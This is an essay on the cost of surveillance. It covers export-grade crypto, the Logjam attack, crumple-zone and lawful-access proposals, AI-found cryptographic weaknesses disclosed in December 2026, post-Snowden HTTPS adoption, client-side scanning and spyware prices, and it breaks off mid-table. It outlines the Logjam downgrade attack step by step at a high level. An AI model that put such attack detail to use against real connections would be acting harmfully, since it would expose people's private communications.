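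In 1996, Lotus began selling a version of partial escrow in Notes, its email and office program. The export edition used 64-bit keys, but each message included 24 of those bits, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to find the other 40 bits. Anyone else had to find all 64, a search about 16.8 million (2^24) times as long.

With custom chips at 1996 prices, the NSA would have paid about a tenth of a cent per message and any other agency about $9,700. (The ratio is below 16.8 million because the 40-bit price is rounded up.) For $1 million, the NSA could have read a billion messages and another agency about 100. The scheme therefore protected reasonably well against foreign spies but hardly at all against bulk reading by the NSA. Lotus could have raised the NSA's cost to $38 a message by giving it eight bits instead of 24, leaving 56 to find.

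The other agency could also have stolen the single private key that the NSA used to read its 24 bits. Anyone with that key could have decrypted the mail of any Notes customer abroad with no more computation than the NSA needed. Those customers included members of the Swedish parliament, which caused some embarrassment when a Swedish newspaper reported the arrangement in 1997.

### Logjam

The United States relaxed its export rules around 2000, but the weak ciphers stayed in the software. In 2015, David Adrian and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that this left many websites open to an attack they named Logjam. The attack targets Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a method that lets two computers with no prior contact agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens.

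The two computers use a public prime p and a public number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when g^a is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for g^b. Each can then work out the remainder for g^(ab), which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the two remainders has to recover a or b. This is called the discrete logarithm problem, and solving it is very slow when p is large.

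In the fastest known method of attack, the number field sieve, most of the work depends only on the prime p, and not on a and b, which are new for each connection. The attacker first builds a large table of logarithms for p, and can then use it to find the secret behind any connection that relies on that prime. Programmers had thought it harmless to share primes, so millions of servers used the few that came with their software.

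The researchers attacked connections to web servers that still accepted "export-grade" Diffie-Hellman, with a prime of 512 bits:

1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary secure connection. An attacker on the line changes the request so that it asks for the export-grade version.
2. The server answers with its 512-bit prime and its half of the exchange, and signs them. The signature doesn't cover the type of connection requested, so the browser accepts the answer as a reply to its original request.
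3. The attacker uses the table for that prime to recover the server's secret number and calculates the connection's keys.
4. With these keys, the attacker forges the closing messages that browser and server use to check for tampering, and can then read or change everything they exchange.

Building the table for one prime took a week, and recovering each secret then took a median of 70 seconds. Among the million most popular websites, about 8.4 per cent of those that used encryption accepted export-grade connections, and 82 per cent of that group used the same prime. A week's work therefore exposed connections to about 7 per cent of the sites that used encryption.

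The table took about ten core-years to compute (one core-year is one processor core working for a year), and each connection took about ten core-minutes. At an assumed price of one cent per core-hour, the table cost roughly $900 and each connection a sixth of a cent. Preparing to attack 50,000 servers would cost $45 million if each had its own prime, but only $900 because they shared one. Even a table that cost a million times more would not protect any one user if everybody shared the prime, because an agency that bought the table to target someone else could use it against that user too.

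The paper estimated that computing a table for one 1,024-bit prime, a size then in common use, would take 45 million core-years, or about a year on specialised hardware costing a few hundred million dollars. A table for one such prime would let an agency eavesdrop on connections to 18 per cent of the top million HTTPS sites, and a table for a second would do the same for 66 per cent of the servers for a common type of VPN. The agency wouldn't have to alter any traffic, so nobody could detect the eavesdropping. Leaked documents about the NSA's attacks on VPNs were consistent with such a capability, though they did not prove it.

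Breaking each 1,024-bit connection would still take about 30 core-days, or $7 at the same assumed price. A billion connections would cost $7 billion, so an agency without cheaper hardware would still have to choose which to read. Logjam's clearest evidence about shared components is at 512 bits, where the researchers carried out the attack. Browsers responded by refusing short primes, and the paper recommended that servers move to longer primes or to elliptic-curve key exchange, a newer method that the number field sieve doesn't work against.

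### Crumple zones

Charles Wright and Mayank Varia's *Crypto Crumple Zones* (2018) turned the Logjam cost structure into a design. The name comes from the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the passengers. The scheme adds two puzzles to ordinary encryption. To read anything, an agency must first solve a "gatekeeper" puzzle, which is a Diffie-Hellman problem of the kind Adrian and colleagues studied. It must then solve a separate puzzle for each message by trying candidate keys one by one.

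Wright and Varia estimated that the gatekeeper could cost between $100 million and several billion dollars, and each message between $1,000 and $1 million. According to Monteiro, they matched part of the puzzle to Bitcoin miners' calculations so they could predict its real price with some confidence.

The gatekeeper is a fixed cost that keeps out criminals and small organisations, so any limit on mass surveillance by a government has to come from the price per message. If an agency has $1 billion a year, the gatekeeper costs $500 million and each message costs $10,000, the agency can read 50,000 messages in the first year. Somebody who sends 50 messages a day sends about 18,000 a year, so that year's budget would not cover everything three such people send. At $1,000 a message, reading one day of that person's messages would cost $50,000, about the same as the average American wiretap mentioned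 earlier.

Police want such access because end-to-end encryption has made many warrants served on messaging companies useless. James Comey, then the FBI director, complained in 2014 that investigators could not always get evidence even with lawful authority. Wright (2018), in a talk also called *Crypto Crumple Zones*, argued that the debate had become a choice between giving the police nothing and, in effect, everything. Crumple zones would let them pursue a few serious cases. They also need no central store of keys that could be stolen, and the government would do most of the work and pay for it.

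But the price is hard to keep stable. Varia told GCN (2018), a magazine for government technology staff, that the gatekeeper might change every year or two, and that other kinds of organisations should be unable to solve it even a few years later. A new gatekeeper makes the agency pay again to read new messages. It doesn't protect messages that someone has already copied, because the solution to the old puzzle still opens them. If computing costs halve every 18 months, a message that costs $10,000 to open today will cost about $10 in 15 years and one cent in 30. A designer could start with a higher price, but then today's investigators couldn't afford it.

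Any rich organisation could pay to break the cipher, not only a lawful government. Blaze and colleagues had observed that a $300 million code-breaking machine would cost less than the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship the United States built to salvage one Russian submarine. Several foreign intelligence services could pay that, and they wouldn't need a warrant. A county police force investigating a murder couldn't, and would have to ask a national agency for help. A small country's police might be unable to read its citizens' messages while a larger country's spies could. The price would differ even between governments, since custom chips were about 130 times cheaper per DES key than programmable ones.

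Suspects could also avoid the scheme by using software without the puzzles, which costs no more to run. A government would have to require crumpling by law, and Wright expected technology companies to oppose this. The law would apply mainly to people with no particular reason to hide.

Some of these objections don't apply to data that has no protection to begin with. Wright and Varia's *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* proposes that internet providers crumple their own records of who connected to whom. Governments can often demand such records with little oversight, so the puzzles would raise the price of surveillance here, whereas they would lower it in a secure messaging app. The provider could choose a puzzle hard enough to prevent bulk use and easy enough for a genuine investigation. Stored copies would still get cheaper to open over time, but without the puzzles the government could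 read them for free.

### Making access awkward or public

Other researchers have looked for limits that don't depend on the price of computing. Monteiro groups their designs as "lawful-surveillance protocols". Stefan Savage's 2018 proposal would store each phone's unlocking key on the phone itself. The police would have to seize the phone, hold it for a set period and get the manufacturer's help, and the phone would show its owner what had happened. Faster computers would not shorten the wait or remove the need to seize the phone, so this per-target cost should last longer than a puzzle. The proposal's weak point is the manufacturer's key, which staff would have to use often and thieves would want.

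A 2020 proposal by Sacha Servan-Schreiber and Archer Wheeler replaces the manufacturer with several custodians, such as courts and universities, and randomly chosen "jurors". The custodians would have to approve an unlocking request, and the police would then have to find the jurors and get physical access to their devices. The police would have to find more jurors for every extra phone. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler concede that the scheme fails against a government that can secretly coerce the custodians or routinely silence the jurors.

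Messages in transit are harder to handle, because modern apps keep changing their keys and the police want to read the messages remotely. In ARLEAS, a 2021 design by Matthew Green, Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer, the police could decrypt a message only with a judge's authorisation and proof that they had published information about the interception in a public ledger. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) similarly suggests a public log in which each entry can target only one device, so that anyone can count the targets. Adding another entry would cost almost nothing, so these schemes rely on voters, courts or an oversight board to object when the number of targets gets too large, which is a reasonable hope only in some countries.

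According to Monteiro, researchers on both sides agree that none of the proposals is ready for billions of phones. Monteiro would object even if one were, because all these schemes build access into everybody's device, including those of people whom nobody suspects. An assessment that considers only security misses this problem. Critics of crumple zones have questioned their safety, their transparency and their usefulness to the police, but Monteiro finds none who challenged the premise that computing costs can restore the old balance between privacy and policing. The history of 40- and 56-bit keys gives some reason to challenge it, since computing costs keep falling.

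### The findings of December 2026

A mathematical discovery can lower the cost of breaking a cipher much faster than better chips can. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported them to the American government and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

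OpenAI and Anthropic did not name the affected ciphers, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) reported on 6 December, in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, that neither the companies nor the government had explained whether the findings break a cipher completely or only weaken the assumptions behind it. The difference matters because, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, an advance against a mathematical problem does not necessarily break the standards built on it.

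The government had already hinted at the findings. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer, noticed that the agency's list of algorithms to look for included the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, an older system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Valsorda concluded that the curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred RSA and a larger curve in earlier guidance.

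Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. This may be a disclosure or only cautious advice, since a large quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic curves. It isn't clear from the public evidence which ciphers are weaker.

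In the cost model, finding a mathematical weakness is a fixed cost that attackers can share even more widely than a Logjam table. The table works for a single prime, while a new method may work for every key of a certain type, and anyone who learns the method can use it without repeating the research. AI makes that research cheaper. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could do the same, and the joint statement notes that "American labs are not the only research labs".

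The cost of each further key is still secret. The government said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread" threat. Valsorda suggests that this could describe an attack barely practical and too expensive for most organisations. If so, the affected ciphers now resemble an unintended crumple zone, and the price of breaking them will fall as people improve the attack.

The damage also depends on what a key is used for. Most web connections today use fresh secrets for the key exchange, so an attacker who paid $1 million to recover one would normally be able to read only one connection. For the same money, the attacker might instead recover the key a website uses to prove its identity, and could then impersonate the site to all its visitors until the site replaced the key. The keys of the organisations that vouch for websites would be worth even more. An attack that is far too expensive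 for reading ordinary messages one by one could therefore still be worth the money against a key that millions of people rely on.

Messages that someone has already recorded pose the same problem as under crumple zones, because new ciphers can't protect them. The NSA warned that adversaries were collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while few people will care by then who can see their Amazon purchases. That is a fair point about purchases, but it applies less to a journalist's sources if the price of decryption falls within ten years.

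### Moving to the post-quantum standards

NIST, the American standards institute, published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). According to the statement, the undisclosed weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

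Anthropic had published a separate result about the newer ciphers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on 30 November. These ciphers depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and Anthropic had found a new quantum algorithm for attacking lattices with a certain structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that against the current standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. But the attack shows that lengthening the keys in a certain way would add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. CIRG expects the attack to be improved and still recommends moving to the new standards.

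In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency because the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. One answer is a hybrid, which combines an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to oppose hybrids but now allows them. The most widely available one pairs ML-KEM with X25519, one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. If Valsorda is right, X25519 adds less protection than users expect, and they depend mostly on ML-KEM.

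ML-KEM avoids the mistake behind Logjam. Each public key comes with its own randomly generated lattice, so an attacker cannot prepare one table and use it against everybody. NewHope's designers, with Logjam in mind, had adopted fresh lattices for their earlier system in 2016 to prevent what they called "all-for-the-price-of-one attacks". But fresh lattices don't protect against a better method for solving the lattice problem itself, which would lower the cost of attacking every user. CIRG therefore wants NIST to standardise further systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, and wants engineers to build software that can replace a broken cipher quickly.

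## Encrypting internet traffic after the Snowden disclosures

In 2013, most web pages and most email between mail servers crossed the internet unencrypted. In June of that year, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied from the agency. They described taps on communication lines, secret court orders and agreements under which companies handed over metadata. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* (Farrell, Badii and colleagues, 2023) gives four views of what followed. Farzaneh Badii, who writes there about human rights, recalls that many engineers had thought habitual surveillance of everybody was too expensive to be practical. They were wrong, and after the disclosures they began working to make it more expensive.

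### A goal for engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's protocols, discussed the disclosures at a meeting in Vancouver on 6 November 2013. Schneier, who had helped journalists interpret Snowden's documents, spoke first. According to the IETF's transcript (2013), he told the engineers that "we have made surveillance too cheap". He said that storing data cost less than deleting it, that companies were already collecting it for their own purposes, and that the NSA had obtained a copy. The agency had a big budget, he said, but the same limits as everybody else, and he wanted to make eavesdropping so expensive that it would have to abandon wholesale collection and pick targets. He proposed encrypting as much traffic as possible on the internet's main lines, spreading email over thousands of providers again (as McCarthy would suggest the next year) and better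 securing people's own devices.

Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union made the same case in a public conversation with Snowden in March 2014, which Gizmodo reported in *Surveillance must become “too expensive” before we have privacy*. Soghoian said it was "game over no matter what" for anyone the NSA had targeted, but encryption would make bulk surveillance too expensive and so prevent the agency from spying on innocent people. Snowden added that agencies would have to choose a person before collecting that person's messages. They could no longer search old recordings to find out what somebody had said in 2008. Phone companies' records let the police look up people's past movements in this way.

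The IETF adopted the goal as policy in May 2014, after more than 1,000 emails about the final draft. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), usually cited as RFC 7258, committed it to protocols that make pervasive monitoring "significantly more expensive or infeasible". The document defines pervasive monitoring as indiscriminate, very large-scale surveillance by any technique. It promises mitigation, which need not prevent an attack. It is enough to raise the attacker's costs, force a covert attack into the open, or make discovery more likely. Protocol designers must have a good answer if asked how their design takes monitoring into account.

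Farrell and Tschofenig make no exception for the police or friendly governments, because a spy, a criminal and an advertiser can all use the same methods, and a protocol can't distinguish between them. They leave law and politics to others, and they admit that the IETF can't make anyone use its protocols.

### Copying traffic and interfering with it

An agency that taps a cable carrying unencrypted text can read the messages just by copying them, and neither the sender nor the receiver can notice. Once the tap is in place, collecting another person's email takes only the storage and computing needed to handle it.

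HTTPS is HTTP, the web's ordinary protocol, sent over a connection encrypted with TLS, which many people still call by its older name, SSL. Someone who taps an HTTPS connection can see the addresses of the two machines, the timing and size of what they send, and often the name of the website. The rest is scrambled, and to read it the eavesdropper has to get around the encryption.

| Way round the encryption | Cost of one more person | Who might notice |
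|---|---|---|
| Impersonate the website while the person connects | Equipment in the path of that person's traffic | The browser or the website |
| Obtain the website's private key | Almost nothing, if one key opens all its users' traffic | The website, if it detects the theft |
| Compel the company that runs the website | Almost nothing under an order for all customers, more if each needs an order | The company, which may object |
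| Break into the person's phone or computer | An attack on one more device | The owner, or a security researcher |

Only the first and last methods reliably require separate work for each person watched. The middle two can still take little work per person when used in bulk, so encrypting traffic on the cables could not be enough by itself.

Bellovin (2014), in *Protecting the Internet Against Large-Scale Passive Monitoring*, explained why it is hard to use impersonation against a whole population. An attacker who only listens needs a copy of the traffic, but one who interferes has to be in the path of every conversation and have enough bandwidth to relay all of it. A distant attacking machine delays the traffic and an overloaded one drops some of it, so users' connections get worse. Bellovin therefore assumed that a large-scale watcher is skilled and distant but passive. He added that none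 of this holds for people whom an agency has singled out.

The assumption is a good one for whole populations, but active attacks aren't necessarily rare or done by hand. Schneier told the IETF about QUANTUM, the NSA's system for injecting data into people's connections from the internet backbone, and FOXACID, which then selected an attack for the person's machine. This automation lowers the cost of each attack, but the agency still has to choose whom to attack because every use risks exposing the method.

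### Some protection for everybody

For years the IETF's security specialists had wanted connections to be both encrypted and authenticated, meaning that each side could verify the other's identity. Farrell suggested in Vancouver that they had perhaps insisted too much on this. Authentication was hard to set up, so many people who couldn't manage it used no encryption at all. Herley's complaint about security advice applies here too, because treating an incomplete defence as worthless leaves people with none.

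The alternative is opportunistic security, which Viktor Dukhovni set out for the IETF in RFC 7435 in December 2014. For example, when one company's email server sends a message to another's, it checks whether the receiving server supports encryption. If so, they encrypt the message, even if neither server can prove its identity. If not, the message goes as readable text, as it would have done anyway. An attacker who interferes with the connection can delete the offer to encrypt or pose as the other server, but one who only listens can't read the encrypted messages.

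Bellovin pointed out that protecting traffic is much easier when the attacker only listens. Diffie-Hellman key exchange is enough, and websites need certificates (statements by a trusted organisation that a key belongs to a certain site) only if someone might impersonate them. Three serious flaws in TLS software had made news in the preceding year, and none of them would have helped a passive eavesdropper against connections that used Diffie-Hellman. Bellovin wanted to add such an exchange to every ordinary internet connection, without users having to turn anything on. The simplest version had room for a prime of only about 128 bits, and he worried that an attacker could prepare for that prime once and then decrypt any connection with little further work. The Logjam attack demonstrated this danger with longer primes six months later.

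Fresh Diffie-Hellman secrets also provide forward secrecy: someone who steals a website's long-term key can't use it to decrypt recordings of earlier connections. In the older method, the browser encrypted each connection's secret with the website's public key, so anyone who had recorded the traffic and later obtained the matching private key could read it all. If stealing that key costs $1 million and the website has ten million users, the thief pays ten cents per user to read their recorded traffic. With forward secrecy, the thief spends the same $1 million and can't decrypt any of the recordings. The thief can still use the key to impersonate the website in future, but that is an active attack, with the bandwidth and the risk that Bellovin described. TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, dropped the older method.

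Encrypting everyone's traffic also helps people who need to hide something. When encryption was unusual, using it could be enough to attract an agency's attention, as Bellovin noted. Once shopping and weather forecasts are encrypted too, an agency can no longer pick targets by looking for people who use encryption.

### Yahoo, Google and the growth of HTTPS

Schneier's best evidence that encrypting traffic limits surveillance came from the NSA's collection of email contact lists from the internet backbone. Google encrypted its connections by default and Yahoo did not. The NSA collected about ten times as much from Yahoo's users as from Google's, although Schneier was sure Google had many more users. If Google had ten times as many, which was only his guess, the NSA was collecting about a hundred times as much per Yahoo user as per Google user.

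The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one kind of data from one kind of tap. In a programme called MUSCULAR, the NSA also collected data from the links between the two companies' own data centres, which SSL did not protect. Google's users were therefore safer on the cables between their homes and Google than they were overall. Schneier took MUSCULAR as further evidence that encryption works, since the agency had turned to unencrypted links. That is fair, but it also means that a low figure at one tap does not rule out a higher one elsewhere.

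The share of web traffic that a passive tap can read has since become very small. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026* cites Google figures showing that HTTPS rose from about 30 to 45 per cent of Chrome traffic in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95 to 99 per cent by 2020. Chromium Blog (2016) reported in November 2016 that more than half of the pages loaded on desktop computers were encrypted. Growth slowed after 2020, partly because the remaining traffic included private sites such as office networks and home routers. Cloudwards' *Google Chrome Will Make HTTPS Default in October 2026* puts the share on public sites at about 97 per cent for Linux users and over 99 per cent on Android and Mac. The share is lower when automated traffic is included, with TechnologyChecker's *HTTPS Usage Statistics Q3 2026* reporting that 95 per cent of all requests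 on Cloudflare's network used HTTPS in the third quarter of 2026.

Snowden's documents were one of several reasons that more websites adopted encryption. The certificates that sites need for encryption used to be expensive and difficult to get. Let's Encrypt, a project that issued its first certificates in 2015, made them free and easy to install, and Google began to rank unencrypted sites lower in its search results. Encryption also spread to email between servers. Bellovin said in 2014 that providers rarely encrypted it, but by 2023, according to Farrell, they encrypted more than 90 per cent.

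In October 2026 Chrome began asking all its users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. The last few per cent of connections that are still unencrypted matter little to an agency that wants to read a whole population's traffic, but they matter more to someone attacking a chosen person, who needs only one insecure connection, as the Chrome team pointed out.

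HTTPS also depends on the keys of the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced on 3 December that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities' keys that use P-256, one of the 256-bit elliptic curves on the NSA's list of the day before. Google mentioned only "increased urgency". (Elliptic curves had come first among Schneier's guesses in 2013 about what the NSA might secretly know how to attack.)

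### Where collection moved

"One doesn't go through strong security, one goes around it," Bellovin writes in his essay for *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*. The easiest way round HTTPS is through the company at the other end, because HTTPS protects a message only on its way to an email provider, which then decrypts it. Under its PRISM programme, the NSA got data by asking the companies directly. If one order can cover many customers, encrypting the cable does not raise the cost of surveilling each of them.

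End-to-end encryption closes that route for the contents of messages, because the provider has no key to hand over. WhatsApp finished extending it to all messages in April 2016, when it had about a billion users, and by 2025 it had more than three billion. Facebook Messenger began making it the default for personal chats in December 2023. These changes have probably raised the per-target cost of reading private messages more than any others. An agency that wants the contents now usually has to get them from the sender's or recipient's phone, or from a backup that the user hasn't encrypted.

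The provider still learns who writes to whom and when. In Vancouver, Schneier said that a private detective hired to eavesdrop on someone would plant a bug and bring back conversations, while one hired to watch the same person would report where they went, whom they met and what they bought, all of which is metadata. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, once said, "We kill people based on metadata."

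Engineers have hidden some metadata. They have encrypted many of the look-ups that devices use to find websites' addresses, and in 2023 they were working on hiding the website's name when a browser connects. Phones can change the identifiers they show to Wi-Fi networks. But somebody has to know where to deliver a message, and Bellovin warns that hiding metadata from one party often means trusting another, which may be dishonest or become a target itself. If a single company handles the look-ups for millions of people, an agency can go to that company instead of tapping their many internet providers.

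Companies also collect a great deal of data because their business depends on it. Farrell thinks that engineers got a lot right after 2013 but did much less about commercial surveillance, which internet protocols can't prevent once a company has the data. He adds that it annoys them less when their own employers are responsible. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism*, Schneier gives two examples of such data reaching the state: Amazon shares footage from its Ring doorbells with the police, and Flock shares its records of car number plates. In both cases, the company has already paid to collect the data.

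Schneier concluded in 2023 that engineers had done a lot to secure the internet but that the American government had not done its part. The NSA had cancelled a few programmes, but he doubted that it was any less aggressive about bulk or targeted surveillance. Outsiders can't check this, since the agency's current methods are secret and Snowden's documents mostly date from 2012 or earlier. The growth of HTTPS shows that one method of collection now yields much less, but not how much the agencies collect in total.

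### Kamp's warning about politics

Kamp says cryptography can't help with location records, but he objects to encrypting traffic because encryption protects it too strongly. In *More Encryption Means Less Privacy* (2016), he points out that nobody can break properly configured TLS, even with a court order. Democracies don't usually treat privacy as absolute, and the Fourth Amendment itself describes how the police may get a warrant to search somebody's house. Kamp therefore expects that politicians who can't decrypt one criminal's messages will weaken encryption for everybody, since they have the laws, courts and police to do it. He thinks engineers forgot the military and police wisdom of leaving an opponent some option easier than destroying you.

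In the cost model's terms, Kamp expects that if lawful access to one suspect becomes impossibly expensive, governments will take on the large fixed cost of legislation that makes access to everyone cheap. He cited Kazakhstan, which wanted to place state monitors in the middle of all encrypted traffic; France, which he said forbade online anonymity; and American plans for backdoors (deliberate means of access).

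In *Security vs. Surveillance*, an essay published the same year, Schneier argues that governments can still reach a suspect by breaking into the suspect's computer, because computers are so insecure that a skilled and well-funded attacker who targets a particular one will get in. Encryption only takes away their ability to listen to everyone. This works better for the NSA than for a small police force, which may not be able to afford the attack. Schneier also argues that backdoors end up being used by people other than those who ordered them. Vodafone built access to its Greek network for the Greek government, and in 2004 and 2005 someone used it to spy on that government.

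Governments were also asking for access long before encryption was common. In Vancouver, Brian Carpenter, a former chair of the IETF, recalled that many of them had tried to restrict strong cryptography in the 1990s. Around 2000 they wanted wiretapping features in the internet's protocols, and the IETF declined to consider them. Most web traffic was still unencrypted then, but that had not satisfied governments.

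Later events partly support Kamp. In 2019 Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a government certificate that would let it decrypt their web traffic. Bellovin's model leaves out this kind of case, in which a state that controls the network and can pressure users is able to mount an active attack on a whole population. But the attack was conspicuous, and the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Safari blocked the certificate the following month. Other governments have mostly not interfered with HTTPS, presumably because they can still request the data from the company that receives it. They have fought hardest over end-to-end encryption, where no company receives readable data. Bellovin wrote in 2023 that Australia and Britain were moving to restrict encryption and that the US Congress often considered doing so.

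### Who the targets are

*Crypto and empire* (Gürses, Kundnani and van Hoboken, 2016) supports the movement against mass surveillance but objects to how the movement describes the problem. Its advocates contrast mass with targeted surveillance, propose encryption as the remedy and justify encryption in economic terms. The paper argues that this draws attention away from politics, especially from the racial, gendered, classed and colonial character of the surveillance, and from the people who suffer targeted surveillance and the state violence that goes with it.

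Soghoian's argument is an example of what they mean. If the purpose is to protect "innocent people", and the NSA's targets must expect to lose, it is easy to assume that the targets are guilty. The number of people an agency can afford to watch doesn't show whether that is true. An agency that can afford to watch 60,000 people might choose all of them from a minority of 600,000. One in ten members of the minority would then be under surveillance, while everybody else would be practically free of it. The per-target cost would be high, as advocates want, but the minority might notice no improvement.

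The computer scientist George Danezis, whose work the article had discussed, replied within two days. The three drafted a response that quotes him, which the Brussels arts organisation Constant keeps online. Danezis asked whether the programmes select people by race or class, or simply serve national and economic interests. He also thought the article defined politics too narrowly, because people who oppose surveillance in the name of the rule of law, good government or even economics are making political arguments too. He cited a case of surveillance in Greece where, he argued, only technical protection and control over technology could have made a difference.

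In the draft, the three answer that political elites don't work out their interests separately from race and class. They add that the Greek case concerned surveillance of the elite, and that migrants and refugees in Greece would have a different experience. If experts agree on a programme only because such people are absent from the discussion, their agreement proves little. The three call encryption a good response and say that the way people frame the problem matters.

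A cost argument can't decide whom a government may watch. That decision needs law, and people from the groups under surveillance should have a say in it. But encryption partly fills a gap in the law. As Schneier told the IETF, American limits on the NSA mostly protect Americans, while a Yemeni's or a Belgian's encrypted message is as hard to read as a Californian's. Raising the cost of bulk collection also helps members of a minority whom an agency would otherwise have picked out by searching everyone's messages.

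### Scanning messages before encryption

Client-side scanning would let a company or government check the contents of end-to-end encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. The check takes place on the user's phone, before the phone encrypts anything:

1. The app computes a short fingerprint of a photograph, designed to stay nearly the same if someone resizes or slightly alters the picture.
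2. It compares the fingerprint with a list made from known illegal images, usually of child sexual abuse.
3. If there is no match, the app encrypts and sends the photograph as usual. If there is a match, it can block the photograph or report it.

Other versions use AI models to look for uncatalogued abuse images or for adults trying to groom children. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to fingerprint photos being uploaded to iCloud. Its staff would have reviewed an account only after about 30 matches. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 after protests from security researchers and privacy groups.

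The fixed cost of scanning is writing the software, compiling the list and getting both onto people's phones. After that, the scanning runs on the phones, and their owners pay for the electricity. Adding another person costs almost nothing, whereas without scanning the police would have to break into that person's phone.

The remaining cost is checking the results. Suppose people send ten billion photographs a day through a service and the scanner wrongly flags one in a million. Staff would have to review 10,000 innocent photographs each day. A model that searches for new images and wrongly flags one in a thousand would give them ten million. That would be an enormous job for human reviewers, so a company would be tempted to give it to another AI model.

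Supporters of scanning argue that end-to-end encryption prevents companies from finding and reporting child abuse images the way they used to, and that the children in those images have a right to privacy too. They say that with an accurate fingerprint list, nobody reads an innocent person's messages, and for most people a scan reveals only that nothing matched. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence officials, argued in 2022 that such systems could be made safe enough to be worth pursuing.

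Fourteen computer scientists, including Schneier, Bellovin and Diffie, had argued the opposite in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). Their main worry was that a scanner can search for whatever is on its list. A government could add political leaflets or a banned song, and users could not check, because the list would contain only fingerprints. Once a scanner has been built for one purpose, using it for others adds little cost. Supporters answer that courts or independent auditors could control the list. They could in some countries, but people would then rely on legal protection alone, because reading everyone's messages would no longer be difficult in practice. Determined criminals could switch to an app without a scanner.

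In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call "Chat Control", that would let authorities order services to detect child abuse material, including in encrypted messages. In November 2023 the European Parliament took the position that such orders should apply only to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and should exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. The member states' governments took longer to agree. Germany came out against compulsory scanning of private chats in October 2025, and the next month the governments agreed on a position for negotiations with the Parliament that left out compulsory detection orders.

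The governments' version would make permanent a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules that allowed companies to scan messages voluntarily and was due to expire in April 2026. It would also require services to assess and reduce the risk that people use them for abuse. Opponents feared that this duty would in practice force companies to scan. The Parliament's approach would keep a per-target cost, because an authority would need grounds for suspicion before it could order a search. Under the governments' approach, that cost would depend on the company, and a company that chose to scan would reduce it to nearly zero for all its users.

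## Breaking into phones one at a time

Encryption hides messages in transit, so agencies now have to choose individual people and hack their phones. Schneier and Soghoian count this as a success. Whether they are right depends on how much it costs to hack each additional phone, and on whether that cost will fall.

Hackers break into a phone through flaws in its software. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and a zero-day is a flaw that the phone's maker hasn't fixed yet. Phones have several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits to get through them. One-click attacks work only if the owner opens a link, while zero-click attacks need nothing from the owner. Once installed, spyware can read messages just as the owner does and switch on the microphone. The best-known spyware products, both sold to governments, are Pegasus, from the Israeli company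 NSO Group, and Predator, from a group of companies called Intellexa.

### What the sellers charge

In 2016, NSO charged a $500,000 installation fee plus $650,000 to spy on ten iPhones, the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. A customer could add ten more targets for $150,000 or 100 more for $800,000, and annual maintenance cost 17 per cent of the total price. By 2018, NSO was charging European governments a "standard price" of $7 million to hack 15 devices at a time, plus $1 million or $2 million to reach phones abroad, according to an executive's court testimony reported by The Jerusalem Post.

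Intellexa limited how many phones a customer could watch at once and the total number of infections, which it called a "magazine". SecurityWeek described leaked documents in which Intellexa offered ten phones at a time and a magazine of 100 infections for about $8 million. Another leaked proposal, Intellexa's *Predator Premium National Suite*, allowed 20 phones at a time and 400 infections in total, but only on domestic SIM cards.

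| Offer | Price | What it bought | Price per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
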